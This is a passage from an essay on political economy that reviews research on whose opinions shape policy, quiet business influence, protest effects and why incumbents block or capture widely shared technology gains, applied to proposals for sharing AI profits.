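Andrew Gelman, a statistician, accepted the criticism but doubted that it changed the political picture much. In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires..."?* (2026), a blog post that includes Enns's answers, he pointed out that proposals are still more likely to pass when the affluent favor them more than other people do. He thought most people had taken this from Gilens's work all along, and that readers had understood claims about politicians listening to the rich to mean that politicians listen to them more than to other people.

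Enns gave two answers. The first was that the bonus belongs to α, not β. Politicians don't have figures on how much more the affluent support each proposal than the poor do, so the bonus can't come from their responding to that difference. The second was that the bonus may not help the affluent. In 1986, for example, 17 per cent of them supported a $700 million cut to Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, compared with 6 per cent of low-income people. That gap gave the cut a better chance of passing than its low support would suggest, but most affluent people opposed the cut, so the better chance didn't help them.

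Gelman's challenge is stronger for proposals to share gains than Enns's Medicare example suggests. A payment to everyone, funded by a tax on profits, would probably appeal more to low-income people than to the affluent. By Enns's own estimates, when two proposals have the same affluent support, the one that the affluent like more than low-income people do has about twice the odds of adoption. When two have the same low-income support, the one the affluent like more has about three times the odds. A sharing proposal would have the lower odds in both comparisons.

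Nobody has established the cause. Possible causes include business lobbying, politicians' own preferences, and resistance from people in power who fear losing it. The proposals that low-income people prefer may also be harder to pass for ordinary reasons, such as cost. Which audience advocates should try to persuade depends on which explanation is right. If lobbying is responsible, a few more points of public support may do little, and advocates might do better to win over some of the business groups or find legislators willing to resist them.

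### The very rich are missing

None of these estimates measures the influence of billionaires or large political donors. Enns notes that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could together earn the roughly $155,000 that marked the 90th percentile of income in 2022. Gilens and Page suspected that much of the influence they attributed to the affluent belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires.

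That would require the affluent to be a good stand-in for the very rich. Gilens and Page cited a survey with 13 policy questions, in which the opinions of the top 2 per cent of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10 per cent, but only at 0.69 with those of the average respondent. However, the top 10 per cent includes the top 2 per cent, which raises the first figure. Enns used a survey of wealthy people in the Chicago area, whose median wealth was $7.5 million. Across 66 questions, their opinions correlated at 0.67 with the general public's. Since the opinions of the affluent and the middle correlate at 0.94, the correlation between the affluent and the very rich could be at most about 0.88, so the affluent must resemble the middle more closely than they resemble the very rich.

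The calculation is only approximate because it combines different surveys, but it is enough to show that a teacher's opinions can't stand in for a billionaire's. The very rich, who would include the owners of the leading AI companies, could have enormous influence that doesn't appear in Gilens's data.

### European evidence

Europe is a useful comparison because campaigns there generally depend less on private money. Studies of Europe have used several designs, and Enns's criticism affects those designs differently.

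It applies most directly to studies that copy Gilens's selection of disagreements, as Wouter Schakel did for the Netherlands in 2021. Others keep all the proposals but use the gap between two groups' support to predict adoption. If the gap is the only predictor, simple algebra creates a problem:

β × (affluent support − low-income support) = β × affluent support − β × low-income support

The equation requires the two groups' effects to be equal and opposite, whatever the data. When Enns tested it on artificial data in which the two groups had equal influence, it produced a false statistically significant result in 31 per cent of trials. The usual standard allows 5 per cent.

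*Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe* (Mathisen, Schakel and colleagues, 2023) avoids that problem. It examines whether left-wing governments in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden respond differently to rich and poor. Its equation includes both middle-income support and the gap between affluent and middle-income support. Enns shows that this is equivalent to including each group's support separately, so it can't separate two groups' influence any better than the original equation could.

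That is a weaker objection than Simpson's paradox, since rewriting an equation doesn't make it wrong. How much the objection matters depends on how closely the groups agree in each country, and Enns's demonstration uses American data. Enns hasn't overturned the European results, but they deserve less confidence than before.

Persson and Sundell's *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (2024) compares how well policy in 30 European countries matches the wishes of different income groups, and finds a slightly better match for the rich. Enns's objection to estimates of β doesn't apply in the same way to this comparison, but Gilens's distinction still applies, because a match doesn't show who caused the policy. The study is closer to the American count of wins and losses, and it points to a similarly modest advantage.

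Some US evidence also does not rely on polls. Enns cites a study by Brunner, Ross and Washington that compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how residents of the poorest and richest neighbourhoods had voted on the same proposals. They did not find that poorer people were less well represented. Together, these studies make it unlikely that ordinary citizens have no influence. It is still quite possible that the affluent have a moderate advantage, which may be larger on some subjects than on others.

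### Proposals that nobody polls

All the poll-based studies cover only questions that someone thought worth asking. Gilens and Page say the proposals they studied went beyond what Washington was considering at the time, but accept that no one could sample every possible policy. The proposals also tended to concern fairly prominent subjects, on which ordinary people are more likely to have opinions and perhaps some influence.

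In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people exercise power by keeping an issue from being decided, as well as by winning a decision. Schattschneider's remark about defining the alternatives makes a similar point. If a company persuades a minister to drop a proposed tax before anyone announces it, there may be no poll, no vote and no recorded defeat for the public.

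Suppose advocates draw up 100 proposals that mainly appeal to low-income people and 100 that mainly appeal to the affluent. Ten from the first group and 50 from the second get far enough for a pollster to ask about them, and the government adopts 40 per cent of the polled proposals in each group. A researcher who looked only at the polled proposals would see equal treatment. But only four of the 100 proposals for low-income people would become policy, compared with 20 of those for the affluent.

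The missing proposals could also bias the results in the other direction. Pollsters sometimes ask about popular ideas that no legislator is promoting, and each of these counts as a failure to respond to the public. They also ask repeatedly about the same controversies. Bashir found at least nine questions about NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, and each counted as a separate victory for the affluent.

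For a new technology, proposals missing from the data may matter more than those in it. Few people will have an opinion about a public share in AI profits until somebody works out how it would operate and gets others to discuss it. An adviser could do this by putting a plan to a minister, and a campaign could do it by getting newspapers and pollsters to ask about one. Neither effect would show up in β, which describes only what happens to a proposal after it has reached a poll.

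## How public attention changes who decides

The β in Gilens's data averages proposals that millions of people followed with others that hardly anyone noticed. A government may do what voters want on petrol prices and ignore them on accounting rules, even if polls show equal support in both cases. A campaigner's existing public support might therefore have no effect until people pay attention to the issue.

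A small change to the earlier equation adds salience, meaning how much attention and weight people give an issue:

Policy = α + (b + c × Salience) × (Support − 50)

Support is a percentage, and salience runs from 0 when nobody is watching to 1 when everybody is. Suppose, using invented figures, that b is 0.1 and c is 0.6. A proposal with 60 per cent support then gains 1 percentage point from its popularity when nobody is watching and 7 points when everybody is. A proposal with 40 per cent support loses the same amounts. Attention therefore helps a proposal only if most people support it and still do after hearing the other side.

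### Quiet politics and a Dutch example

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. The rules ended up different in each country, but the managers of large firms got the ones they wanted in all four, often against substantial political opposition. Culpepper calls this quiet politics, because most voters were indifferent to the issue.

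He thinks managers owe this influence more to their lobbying capacity and the deference they receive as experts than to campaign donations. A minister who has to write a takeover rule needs people who understand takeovers, and most of them work for companies. Journalists call the same people for an explanation. A politician who defies the managers risks making a mistake and wins few votes, since hardly anyone is following the issue. If voters start to care, defying the managers can win votes, and reporters have a reason to learn the details themselves.

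Dutch companies, for example, had strong defences against hostile takeovers, in which a buyer purchases a company against its managers' wishes. A typical defence lets a company issue special shares to a friendly foundation, which can then neutralise the unwanted buyer's votes. The Liberal Party (VVD) and the lobby groups of institutional investors, such as pension funds, wanted to weaken these defences. The VVD was in government from 1994 to 2006, yet, according to *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, a well-organised managers' lobby defeated the reforms every time.

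One of the managers' methods was to sit on the committee that wrote the rules. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, describes the Peters Committee of 1997, whose task was to write a voluntary code of good corporate governance. A former chief executive chaired it, and its members came from the association of listed companies, the pension funds and the Amsterdam Stock Exchange. Unions had no seat. Companies essentially ignored the committee's 40 recommendations. Finance scholars regard it as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper points out that it served the managers well because they kept their defences.

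The Dutch case alone is weak evidence because most proposed reforms fail anyway. The comparison between countries is stronger evidence, since managers got their way whether they wanted strict rules or loose ones. *Governance rules often spun by managers* (The Japan Times, 2007) reports that government officials in Japan helped executives frame the debate on takeovers. But the losers in the Netherlands were mainly investors and a governing party, so the Dutch case is better evidence of who prevails when few voters are watching than of what ordinary people would have gained if more had watched.

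Publicity doesn't always turn people against managers, either. In 2017 the American company PPG tried to buy the Dutch paint maker AkzoNobel. DutchNews.nl (2017) reported that the minister Henk Kamp had sided with AkzoNobel's board and that the cabinet was discussing a cooling-off period of 6 to 18 months. Kamp's party, the VVD, had once tried to weaken takeover defences. The employers' lobby also wanted a compulsory cooling-off period, and its chairman presented such bids as a threat to the Netherlands. Because the buyer was foreign, the managers could appeal to the public themselves. Cornelisse, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholders Rights and Shareholder Activism 2025*, still describe Dutch defences as well developed.

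Two Swiss popular votes show the same uncertainty on subjects closer to sharing wealth. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, notes that a united business community lost a vote on executive pay but won one on inheritance tax. Business associations said the tax would kill small and medium-sized firms, the press repeated this, and opinion turned against the tax. Advocates of taxing AI profits should expect a similar campaign, perhaps about harm to start-ups, and should test whether support for the tax survives that argument before seeking more publicity.

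Quiet bargaining can also benefit workers if they have a strong organisation. Culpepper cites research on Denmark, where the dominant unions made deals out of public view much as business did. Citizens who expect to gain from a new technology rarely have an organisation like that.

### Whether attention makes governments more responsive

In *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), Paul Burstein reviewed published studies and concluded that public opinion has a substantial impact on policy. The impact is greater when an issue is more salient, he found, and it remains strong after allowing for the activities of political organisations and elites. He also warned of limits to how far these findings generalise.

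One reason for caution is that studies starting from polls, like Gilens's, mostly cover prominent subjects. *Democracy's Denominator* started instead from hundreds of issues on the US national agenda between 1947 and 2000, and found little or no relationship between opinion and policy. Its findings and those of the poll-based studies could both be right if governments follow opinion on the few issues people watch and mostly ignore it on the rest.

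Neither approach shows that attention causes governments to respond. Politicians may publicise an issue because they are about to do something popular, so attention and responsiveness would rise together even if attention had no effect. A better test would use something that changes how many people mobilise but is unrelated to their opinions.

### Rain on Tax Day

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) uses rainfall to study the effects of protests. On 15 April 2009, the day US income tax returns were due, the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies against the federal government in more than 500 places. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people took part. Rain cut attendance by about 96 protesters per county on average. The paper compares counties that had the same usual chance of rain at that time of year, and tests whether those that happened to stay dry developed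 differently from those where it rained.

| Outcome | Difference where the day was dry |
|---|---|
| Republican share of the 2010 House vote, by county | +1.55 percentage points |
| House members' conservative voting score in 2010 (0 to 100) | +3.2 to 4.3 points |
| Democratic House members who retired before the 2010 election | +9.4 percentage points |
| Residents opposed to raising taxes on incomes above $250,000 | +5.8 percentage points |

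The difference in voting scores is equivalent to politicians already in office casting about one more conservative vote out of 24. Republicans gained about 12 votes for every extra protester. That figure is rough, since the study's nationwide estimate of 3.2 to 5.8 million extra votes implies only about seven.

The effects on House members' votes had not faded by 2010, although newspaper attention mostly had. Newspapers in dry areas printed about one more article on the Tea Party in the week of the rallies, but after that the difference reappeared only around a few later events. But dry counties had about 13 per cent more local organisers in 2010, and larger protests. Madestam and colleagues think people met at the rallies, formed groups and went on persuading their neighbours. A campaign for sharing might therefore get more from a day of publicity by using it to recruit people who will still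 be active a year later.

The design assumes that rain affected votes only by reducing attendance. Madestam and colleagues acknowledge that it could also have made rallies less enjoyable for those who came, or kept reporters away. Either effect would distort the figure of 12 votes per protester, but the rallies would still have mattered. A more serious problem would be if rain affected politics without involving the rallies. In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon lists 194 potential problems of this kind for studies that use weather, and considers all such studies suspect. The list is a strong reason to doubt such studies in general, though it is hard to see how one wet day in April could have changed votes 18 months later except through the rallies.

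Coincidence is harder to rule out, because neighbouring counties get the same rain and often share political trends. If it rained on a region that was already moving left, the shift could look like an effect of small rallies. *Spurious Weather Effects* shows in simulations that standard tests can find a false effect in up to 99 per cent of cases. Madestam and colleagues partly answer this by repeating the analysis with rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008. None of those dates produced a combined effect as large as the one for the day of the rallies. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly believable, but its size is much less certain.

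Like the referendums against public housing, the Tea Party rallies turned public pressure against sharing. The rallies made people more hostile to taxing high incomes.

### Protests with opposite effects

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) found that protest can also damage its own cause. He compared the votes of US counties in the 1964, 1968 and 1972 presidential elections according to whether a protest led by Black Americans had taken place within 100 miles in the previous two years. The Democrats were by then the party more closely associated with civil rights. In counties that were 90 per cent white, nearby nonviolent protest raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points. Protest in which the protesters were violent lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

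Wasow's explanation is that nonviolent and violent protests drew attention to different subjects. Front pages and speeches in Congress mentioned civil rights more often after nonviolent protests, but after violent ones they mentioned riots, even when the police had been restrained. In April 1968, a week after the murder of Martin Luther King Jr., Congress passed a civil rights act that also contained a conservative proposal against rioting.

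Protests don't happen at random, so the counties near them might have changed their votes anyway. Wasow compared each county with itself over time and matched similar counties, but neither step rules out differences he didn't measure. For the violent protests after King's murder, he also used rainfall. By this method, counties near the protests moved 5.6 to 7.9 points away from the Democrats, while rain before the murder or later in April was not linked to how counties voted.

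Mellon's objection applies here too, as does the problem of neighbouring counties sharing both weather and politics. Simple comparisons of the same events gave estimates of 1.6 to 1.8 points, and the rainfall estimates are three to five times as large. That may be because rain changed the protests that mattered most, or because the rainfall estimates reflect something other than protest. The nonviolent result has no rainfall test, so the evidence that peaceful protest helped is weaker than the evidence that violence hurt.

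Neither result necessarily applies to the present. In Stanford Social Innovation Review, the political scientist Ryan Enos points out that racial politics has changed since the 1960s, and that the destruction then was far greater than in recent unrest. A dispute over technology would differ still more. The finding most likely to carry over is that protests about one subject can draw attention to another. If protesters damaged a data centre, for instance, news coverage might focus on policing rather than on who receives AI profits.

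### When attention runs out

Because people can follow only a few political issues at once, Culpepper expects voters to discipline politicians on a small number of subjects and leave most economic rules to organised groups. In an interview with Gultasli, *Populism Is Democracy's Way of the People Telling Elites to 'Listen Harder'*, Culpepper calls corporate scandals "temporary punctuations" in a system that business usually dominates.

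Companies can try to prevent or shorten periods of public attention. In *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, Morgan and Ibsen (2021) argue that the salience of a subject isn't fixed, and that business has several strategies for keeping politics quiet. Culpepper partly disagrees, because voters in most places care about some subjects, such as income taxes, whatever companies do. A proposal to pay every citizen might attract attention in the same way, but the rule that defines a company's taxable profit probably wouldn't.

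Such details can determine how much people receive. Suppose a law promises citizens 10 per cent of a company's AI profits, and the company reports $20 billion, so the public's share is $2 billion. If officials later issue guidance that lets the company deduct $15 billion in licence fees for technology owned by its own foreign subsidiary, the share falls to $500 million. The rate that voters supported is still 10 per cent, and few of them would read the guidance.

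Culpepper also worries that news audiences now often follow different stories, because public attention constrains business only if many people hear about the same events. A campaign could reach millions of people in separate groups without any politician noticing a common demand.

### Stopping a proposal and writing one

The public may also find it easier to stop a policy than to design one. Suppose 70 per cent of voters oppose a tax exemption for AI companies. Even if their reasons differ, the government can satisfy them all by dropping the exemption. Now suppose 70 per cent want the public to share in AI profits, but 30 per cent of voters want cash payments, 25 per cent want a public investment fund and 15 per cent want better hospitals. No plan has a majority, and somebody still has to write the rules for whichever one goes ahead.

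California's privacy law tests this, because popular pressure there did lead to a detailed scheme. In 2018 newspapers revealed that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had taken the data of nearly 90 million Facebook users. As Culpepper told Gultasli, the property developer Alastair Mactaggart used the outrage to push for a popular vote on strong privacy protections. Technology companies preferred to negotiate, and the legislature passed a compromise that year. When amendments threatened to weaken the law, Mactaggart backed a second measure that included provisions to prevent this. Voters approved it in 2020 by a clear majority.

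So the public can do more than block things. Californians obtained a complicated law and later protected it, though they didn't draft it. Mactaggart's campaign supplied a proposal, and the companies helped shape the 2018 compromise. The companies were willing to bargain because voters could otherwise pass a law the companies hadn't negotiated. Much of this depended on a state constitution that lets citizens put laws to a vote, and on Mactaggart being rich and willing to pursue the matter for years. In Washington, where campaigners had no such vote to threaten, members of both parties criticised Facebook's chief executive at a hearing but passed no comparable law.

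American food regulation followed a similar order. Culpepper says that about 200 bills to improve food hygiene failed between 1880 and 1900. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* then exposed conditions in the meat industry, and the scandal gave Congress a reason to regulate food in 1906.

### What this predicts for technology policy

If these accounts are right, persuading the public should matter most for getting a demand onto the agenda and for defeating visible concessions to business. A tax holiday for a named AI company is a good target for a public campaign because voters can easily understand it and politicians can quickly cancel it. Persuading officials and experts should matter most for technical design and enforcement, such as how to define profit, which subsidiaries to include, and how many auditors to employ.

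No study has tested this division directly. Researchers could do so by following several technology bills from announcement to enforcement and recording news coverage and each change to the text. The prediction would be wrong if heavy coverage improved the technical clauses as much as it improved the headline promises, or if well-known concessions regularly survived strong public opposition.

An advocate who accepts the prediction would draft a bill and recruit a few legislators to introduce it before trying to attract attention, because a scandal may hold people's interest for only a few weeks. The advocate would also keep some money and a list of supporters for the years after the bill passes, since Mactaggart needed the voters again within two years.

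## Why those in power may block or capture widely shared gains

The managers who fought off Dutch takeover reforms were defending their companies and their own jobs. Political leaders may have more to lose. If a new technology makes millions of people richer, some may no longer need the government's favour, or may start funding its opponents. A minister who foresees this could agree with every argument for sharing the gains and still refuse to share them.

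The case for expecting such refusals concerns redistributive abundance, a large rise in output whose gains go to most people, including those without power or capital. It has three premises:

1. The change threatens the position of incumbents, the people who hold political or economic power before it arrives.
2. Incumbents can stop the change, or redirect its gains to themselves.
3. Nobody can credibly promise to compensate them for the power they would lose.

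For incumbents to block widely shared gains, they must feel threatened, be able to affect the outcome, and distrust offers of compensation. Incumbents who feel safe have little motive to resist, and those who trust an offer of compensation can accept it instead.

### Losing money and losing power

In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000) ask why some societies fail to adopt the best technology available. They compare the spread of railways in 1850, when the United States had 14,518 km, Britain 9,797 km and Germany 5,856 km, while the Habsburg Empire had 1,357 km and Russia 501 km.

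Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that the groups who block technology are those who have political power and fear losing it. They doubt the common view that groups block technology to avoid losing money, since groups who stood to lose money have rarely managed to stop a major economic change. The Luddites, skilled English weavers whom machines had put out of work, tried and failed. A group with enough power to ban a technology could also probably tax it instead, and would often earn more that way.

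Their model has a monopolist who also controls the government. A rival arrives with a better technology, and the monopolist blocks it if:

(q − s) × income from power + old profit − s × tax on the rival > cost of blocking

Here q is the chance of keeping power after blocking the technology, and s is the chance after allowing it. Suppose power brings an income of 100, the old profit is 20, taxing the rival could raise 50, and blocking costs 5. If the monopolist will certainly keep power either way, the left side is 20 − 50, or −30, so the monopolist lets the rival in and taxes it. If q is 0.9 and s is 0.5, with the same technology and profits, the left side is 40 + 20 − 25, or 35, so the monopolist blocks the rival.

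### A ruler's calculation

Allowing an innovation can reduce a ruler's chance of keeping power, which Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) call the political replacement effect in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*. A ruler weighs this risk against the extra income the innovation brings.

Suppose an innovation raises a ruler's income from holding power from 100 to 120. If it also cuts the chance of staying in power from 0.9 to 0.7, expected income falls from 90 to 84, and the ruler blocks it. A very secure ruler, whose chance falls from 0.99 to 0.98, would adopt it because expected income would rise from 99 to 117.6. An insecure ruler, whose chance falls from 0.5 to 0.45, would also adopt it, since expected income would rise from 50 to 54. With a 20 per cent gain, a ruler is better off blocking the innovation only if it cuts the chance of staying in power by more than a sixth of its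 original value.

Those falls are invented, and different numbers could make the secure ruler the one who blocks. Acemoglu and Robinson's model gives a reason to expect the largest falls in the middle:

Chance of survival after adopting = 0.5 + µ

Chance of survival after refusing = 0.5 + γµ − (α − 1)

Both chances must stay between 0 and 1. The incumbent's advantage over challengers is µ, and γ is how much larger that advantage is when nothing changes. Output after the innovation, relative to output before, is α. The last term lowers the ruler's chances after a refusal because citizens know a successor would bring in the innovation. They have more reason to want a successor when the innovation is worth more. The table uses an α of 1.2 and a γ of 3.

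| Incumbent's advantage (µ) | Survival if the ruler refuses | Survival if the ruler adopts | Expected income if refusing | Expected income if adopting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 30 | 60 | Adopt |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60 | 72 | Adopt |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 90 | 84 | Block |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 100 | 96 | Block |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 100 | 108 | Adopt |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 | 120 | Adopt |

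The ruler with no advantage has to accept the innovation, because refusing would get that ruler thrown out. The ruler with the largest advantage stays in power either way and gains income by accepting it. Only rulers in between are safer if they block it. Citizens would be better off with the innovation in every row.

Acemoglu and Robinson suggest several ways an innovation might weaken a ruler. It can enrich a rival group, which then spends its new wealth on winning power. It can also make threats harder to locate. A ruler with 100 units of troops and two known trouble spots can send 50 to each, but if the new technology could cause unrest in any of ten regions, each gets only 10. Rulers have also survived partly because they suit present conditions, and they may lose that advantage when conditions change.

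Rulers also resist innovation more when holding office brings them other income, such as rents from land that peasants work under feudal obligations. They resist less when the population is well educated, because skilled workers make the innovation more productive. If a technology didn't need skilled workers, an educated population might no longer reduce rulers' resistance.

In this model, a ruler who has just taken office always innovates, partly because Acemoglu and Robinson chose an order of events in which a newcomer adopts the technology before facing any challenge. But real governments do tend to be safest just after an election, which is a reason for advocates to approach them early.

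### Railways and revolution

Acemoglu and Robinson apply the model to nineteenth-century Europe and Japan. They quote the historian Jerome Blum, who wrote that Emperor Francis I of Austria turned down plans for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Russian officials feared that industry would gather discontented workers in the cities and that railways would let them move around. After Russia lost the Crimean War, Alexander II decided that backwardness was more dangerous than change, built railways on a large scale and freed the serfs. The officials' fears proved reasonable, since industrialisation brought urban unrest and, eventually, the revolution of 1905.

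Britain's landowners also stood to lose from industry, which would draw workers off the land and push up wages. But they dominated Parliament, and the House of Lords protected them until the early twentieth century. They gave up power gradually and didn't try to stop the factories. In Prussia, the Junkers, the landed aristocracy, at first opposed industry in the east because they feared it would spread socialism. They became more favourable after the 1848 revolutions, when they allied with industrialists, and the alliance later won them tariffs on imported food.

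Japan's rulers had long restricted foreign trade when an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853. The country then industrialised quickly while strengthening its central government, which left much of industry to a few wealthy families with close ties to the state. The Russian and Japanese cases suggest that a foreign threat can overcome a ruler's fear of change at home. A government that thinks it is racing other countries over a technology may therefore be keen to adopt it, but not necessarily to share the proceeds.

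These histories support the mechanism better than they support the claim about middling security. Rulers in Austria and Russia did block railways because they feared revolution, and historians quote them saying so. But nobody measured how secure each ruling group was. Acemoglu and Robinson partly infer security from the outcomes, and it would be easy to call a group secure because it allowed industry, or threatened because it resisted. They call their interpretation speculative and say it needs proper statistical tests.

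Allowing a technology is also different from sharing its gains. Acemoglu and Robinson think Britain's long fight over the right to vote had more effect on how much the poor would receive than on whether industry would grow. The landowners who accepted factories resisted extending the vote for decades. A secure elite may welcome a bigger economy and still want to keep most of the increase.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

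In the example with survival chances of 0.9 and 0.7, the innovation costs the ruler 6 in expected income, which citizens might gladly pay. The simplest deal would be a pension if the ruler loses office. This happens 30 per cent of the time after adopting, so a pension of 20 would be worth 6 on average, enough to cover the loss.

But the ruler would have to rely on the people who had just taken power to pay the pension. If there is only a one-in-four chance that they will pay, the pension has to be 80, and if there is no chance, no sum is large enough. The ruler couldn't enforce the deal in court, because the new rulers would control the courts. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one side will have a strong incentive to break it later.

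British and German landowners kept some power themselves, which protected them better than a promise would have. A seat in an upper house that can veto laws is more secure than a pension that the next government could cancel. The drawback for everyone else was that the Junkers could also use their position to block national laws they disliked. A technology company with a permanent vote on how the public's share gets spent might do the same.

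The public has a similar problem when those in power make the promise. A government might propose that companies keep their AI profits for ten years while they invest, and that everyone share the profits afterwards. By then the companies could be rich enough to get the sharing cancelled. In his *Nobel Lecture* (2025), Acemoglu distinguishes the power that formal rules give people from the power they get from wealth and organisation. Elites who lose formal power can counteract a democratic reform by spending money on the other kind, for example to influence legislators. Acemoglu and Robinson's *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas* uses the US South to illustrate how economic institutions can outlast a change in political ones.

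Delay is therefore risky for people who expect to share the gains later. The lecture also argues that small differences during periods of disruption, including differences in present decisions about AI, can have large and lasting effects. Citizens who own shares in a fund from the beginning have much more to defend when a later government wants to take it back than citizens who were only promised a fund in ten years.

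### Four ways to respond to an innovation

Frieden and Silve (2022), in *The political reception of innovations*, model an elite that controls economic policy and wants both a high return on what it already owns and as much tax revenue as possible. The elite can take over an innovation, encourage it with low taxes or subsidies, restrict it through taxes and regulation, or block it. Six features of the innovation influence this choice.

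| Feature | Question to ask | Effect on the elite's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Replicability | How easily can others copy it? | The elite can take over only what it can copy |
| Complement or rival | Does it raise or lower the return on what the elite owns? | Elites encourage complements and restrict or block rivals |
| Breadth | How much of the economy does it affect? | A broad effect strengthens either motive |
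| Tie to a place | Can its owners move it abroad? | Elites tax a movable innovation less but gain more by taking it over |
| Concealability | Can people hide it from the state? | Bans and taxes work less well |
| Fixed costs | Does it need a large initial investment? | Few competitors enter, so taking it over pays better |

Railways show how much the second feature can matter. A foreign merchant built a demonstration line in Beijing in 1865, and the Chinese government had it torn up. In 1876, foreign merchants opened a ten-mile line near Shanghai, and within a year a viceroy ordered it dismantled. By 1900 China had only 292 miles of track. In Argentina, where the first line opened in 1857, the landowning elite welcomed railways because they made it cheap to get wheat and beef to the ports. By 1914 the Argentine network was about as extensive as Britain's.

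Frieden and Silve attribute the difference to the elites' economic interests. Railways would let foreign goods into China to compete with the elite's own businesses. But Chinese rulers may also have worried about losing political control, as Russian officials did, and two countries aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Frieden and Silve mostly leave political power out of their model.

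Governments in developing countries have often let foreign companies run a mine until local people learned how, then nationalised it. Egypt and Panama eventually took over their canals in much the same way. Whether the public gained depended on what the government did with the income.

The model also qualifies Acemoglu and Robinson's claim that a secure elite would tax a technology rather than block it. Taxing works well only if the state can find the income and the elite keeps the revenue. An innovation that people can hide is hard to tax or block. If most of the revenue goes to the public, even a secure elite has less to gain from taxing a rival technology and more reason to block it.

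If a law reserves all the revenue from a tax on AI profits for citizens, there may be very little revenue to share. In Frieden and Silve's model, an elite that receives little of the revenue may choose not to tax an innovation that already raises the value of its assets. It may also prefer to run the innovation as a monopoly, which pays it directly. Voters can create a reason to keep the tax by punishing governments that let it lapse, but they have to stay attentive.

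Advanced AI affects much of the economy and needs very large initial investments, and it probably raises the income of people who own data centres or shares in technology companies. These owners would therefore want to encourage or control it. They, at least, would be more likely to capture the gains than to block the technology.

### How many supporters a leader needs

Frieden and Silve cite research finding that countries with narrower ruling coalitions resist innovation more. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, the political scientists Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues give a broader account of why coalition size matters. They distinguish the selectorate, everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, from the winning coalition, the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The winning coalition might be a few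 generals and party officials in a dictatorship, or millions of voters in a democracy.

Suppose a leader can spend a budget of 1,000 either on a public good, such as clean water, worth 5 to every person in the country, or on payments split equally among the winning coalition. Members of a coalition of 50 would get 20 each, so they would prefer the money. If the coalition had 500 members, each would get only 2 and would prefer clean water. The two options are equal at 200 members. In a country of 10,000 people, clean water would be worth 50,000 in total, but a leader with a coalition of 50 would still have good reason not to provide it.

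Supporters in a small coalition also have a strong reason to stay loyal. A challenger may offer them 20 each to switch sides, but can't guarantee them a place in the next coalition. If the challenger will later choose 50 people from a selectorate of 10,000, each supporter has a one-in-200 chance of being chosen, so the offer has an expected value of only 0.10. This is another commitment problem, and it makes a leader with a small coalition and a large selectorate very hard to remove.

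The theory gives more reason to hope for hospitals and power lines than for cash for everyone. If the leader divides the 1,000 equally among 10,000 people, each gets 0.10, while a coalition of 500 could keep 2 each. Even a coalition of 5,000 would do better by excluding the other half. A universal payment makes sense to coalition members mainly if they aren't sure they will be in the coalition next year, or if the law or their own values stop them from excluding others.

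Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, tested the theory by comparing districts within one country, which avoids many of the differences between countries. Districts with small coalitions got more maize vouchers and road construction, while districts with large coalitions got better access to health care and more homes with electricity. This fits the theory only if roads count as private rewards, and many people would call a road a public good. The theory's originators have also conceded a statistical flaw in some of their early tests, though they maintain that coalition size predicts what leaders provide.

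Time in office also seems to matter. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023), in *Political Life Cycles*, found that the longer leaders stay in power, the fewer public goods they provide and the larger the share of their rewards that is private. Coalition size had a bigger effect than time in office. Advocates can't do much about coalition size, but they can choose when to ask, and this result is another reason to ask early.

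### When the majority resists too

Ordinary citizens may also vote against a reform that would make most of them better off. In *Resistance to Reform* (1991), Fernandez and Rodrik show how this can happen even when voters are rational and don't mind risk. In their example, scaled to 100 people, 40 work in an industry that will certainly gain from a reform and 60 work in one that will shrink. Of those 60, 20 will move to better work and gain, while the other 40 will lose. Each gain or loss is $200.

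If everyone knew their own future, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40, because 60 people would gain from it. But the 60 workers in the shrinking industry know only that one in three of them will gain. Each expects (20 × $200 − 40 × $200) ÷ 60, a loss of about $67, so all 60 vote no and the reform fails by 60 to 40.

Uncertainty can also lead people to make the opposite mistake and vote for a reform that leaves most of them worse off. Fernandez and Rodrik point out that voters can repeal such a reform once they see how they fared. When voters reject a good reform, nobody learns who would have gained, so they have no reason to change their minds. Uncertainty therefore favours the status quo. Ciccone, in a comment also called *Resistance to Reform*, disputes that this is always so. He argues that uncertainty can help reforms pass, and that people who move into the industries that gain will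 then vote to keep them.

Fernandez and Rodrik's real-world examples are trade reforms in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey. Authoritarian governments imposed these reforms against the wishes of business owners, who later became the reforms' firmest defenders. This fits the theory, but the examples are all reforms that lasted, and they concern the opinions of business owners more than those of the general public.

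The winners could compensate the losers, but they can't credibly promise to keep paying. The 60 winners gain $12,000 in total and the 40 losers lose $8,000. If each winner paid about $133, every loser would break even and every winner would still be about $67 ahead, so nobody would have a reason to vote no. But once the reform has passed, the 60 winners know who they are and have enough votes to cancel the payments. The workers in the shrinking industry can foresee this. As with the ruler's pension, the deal fails because the people who have to pay later will have the power to stop.

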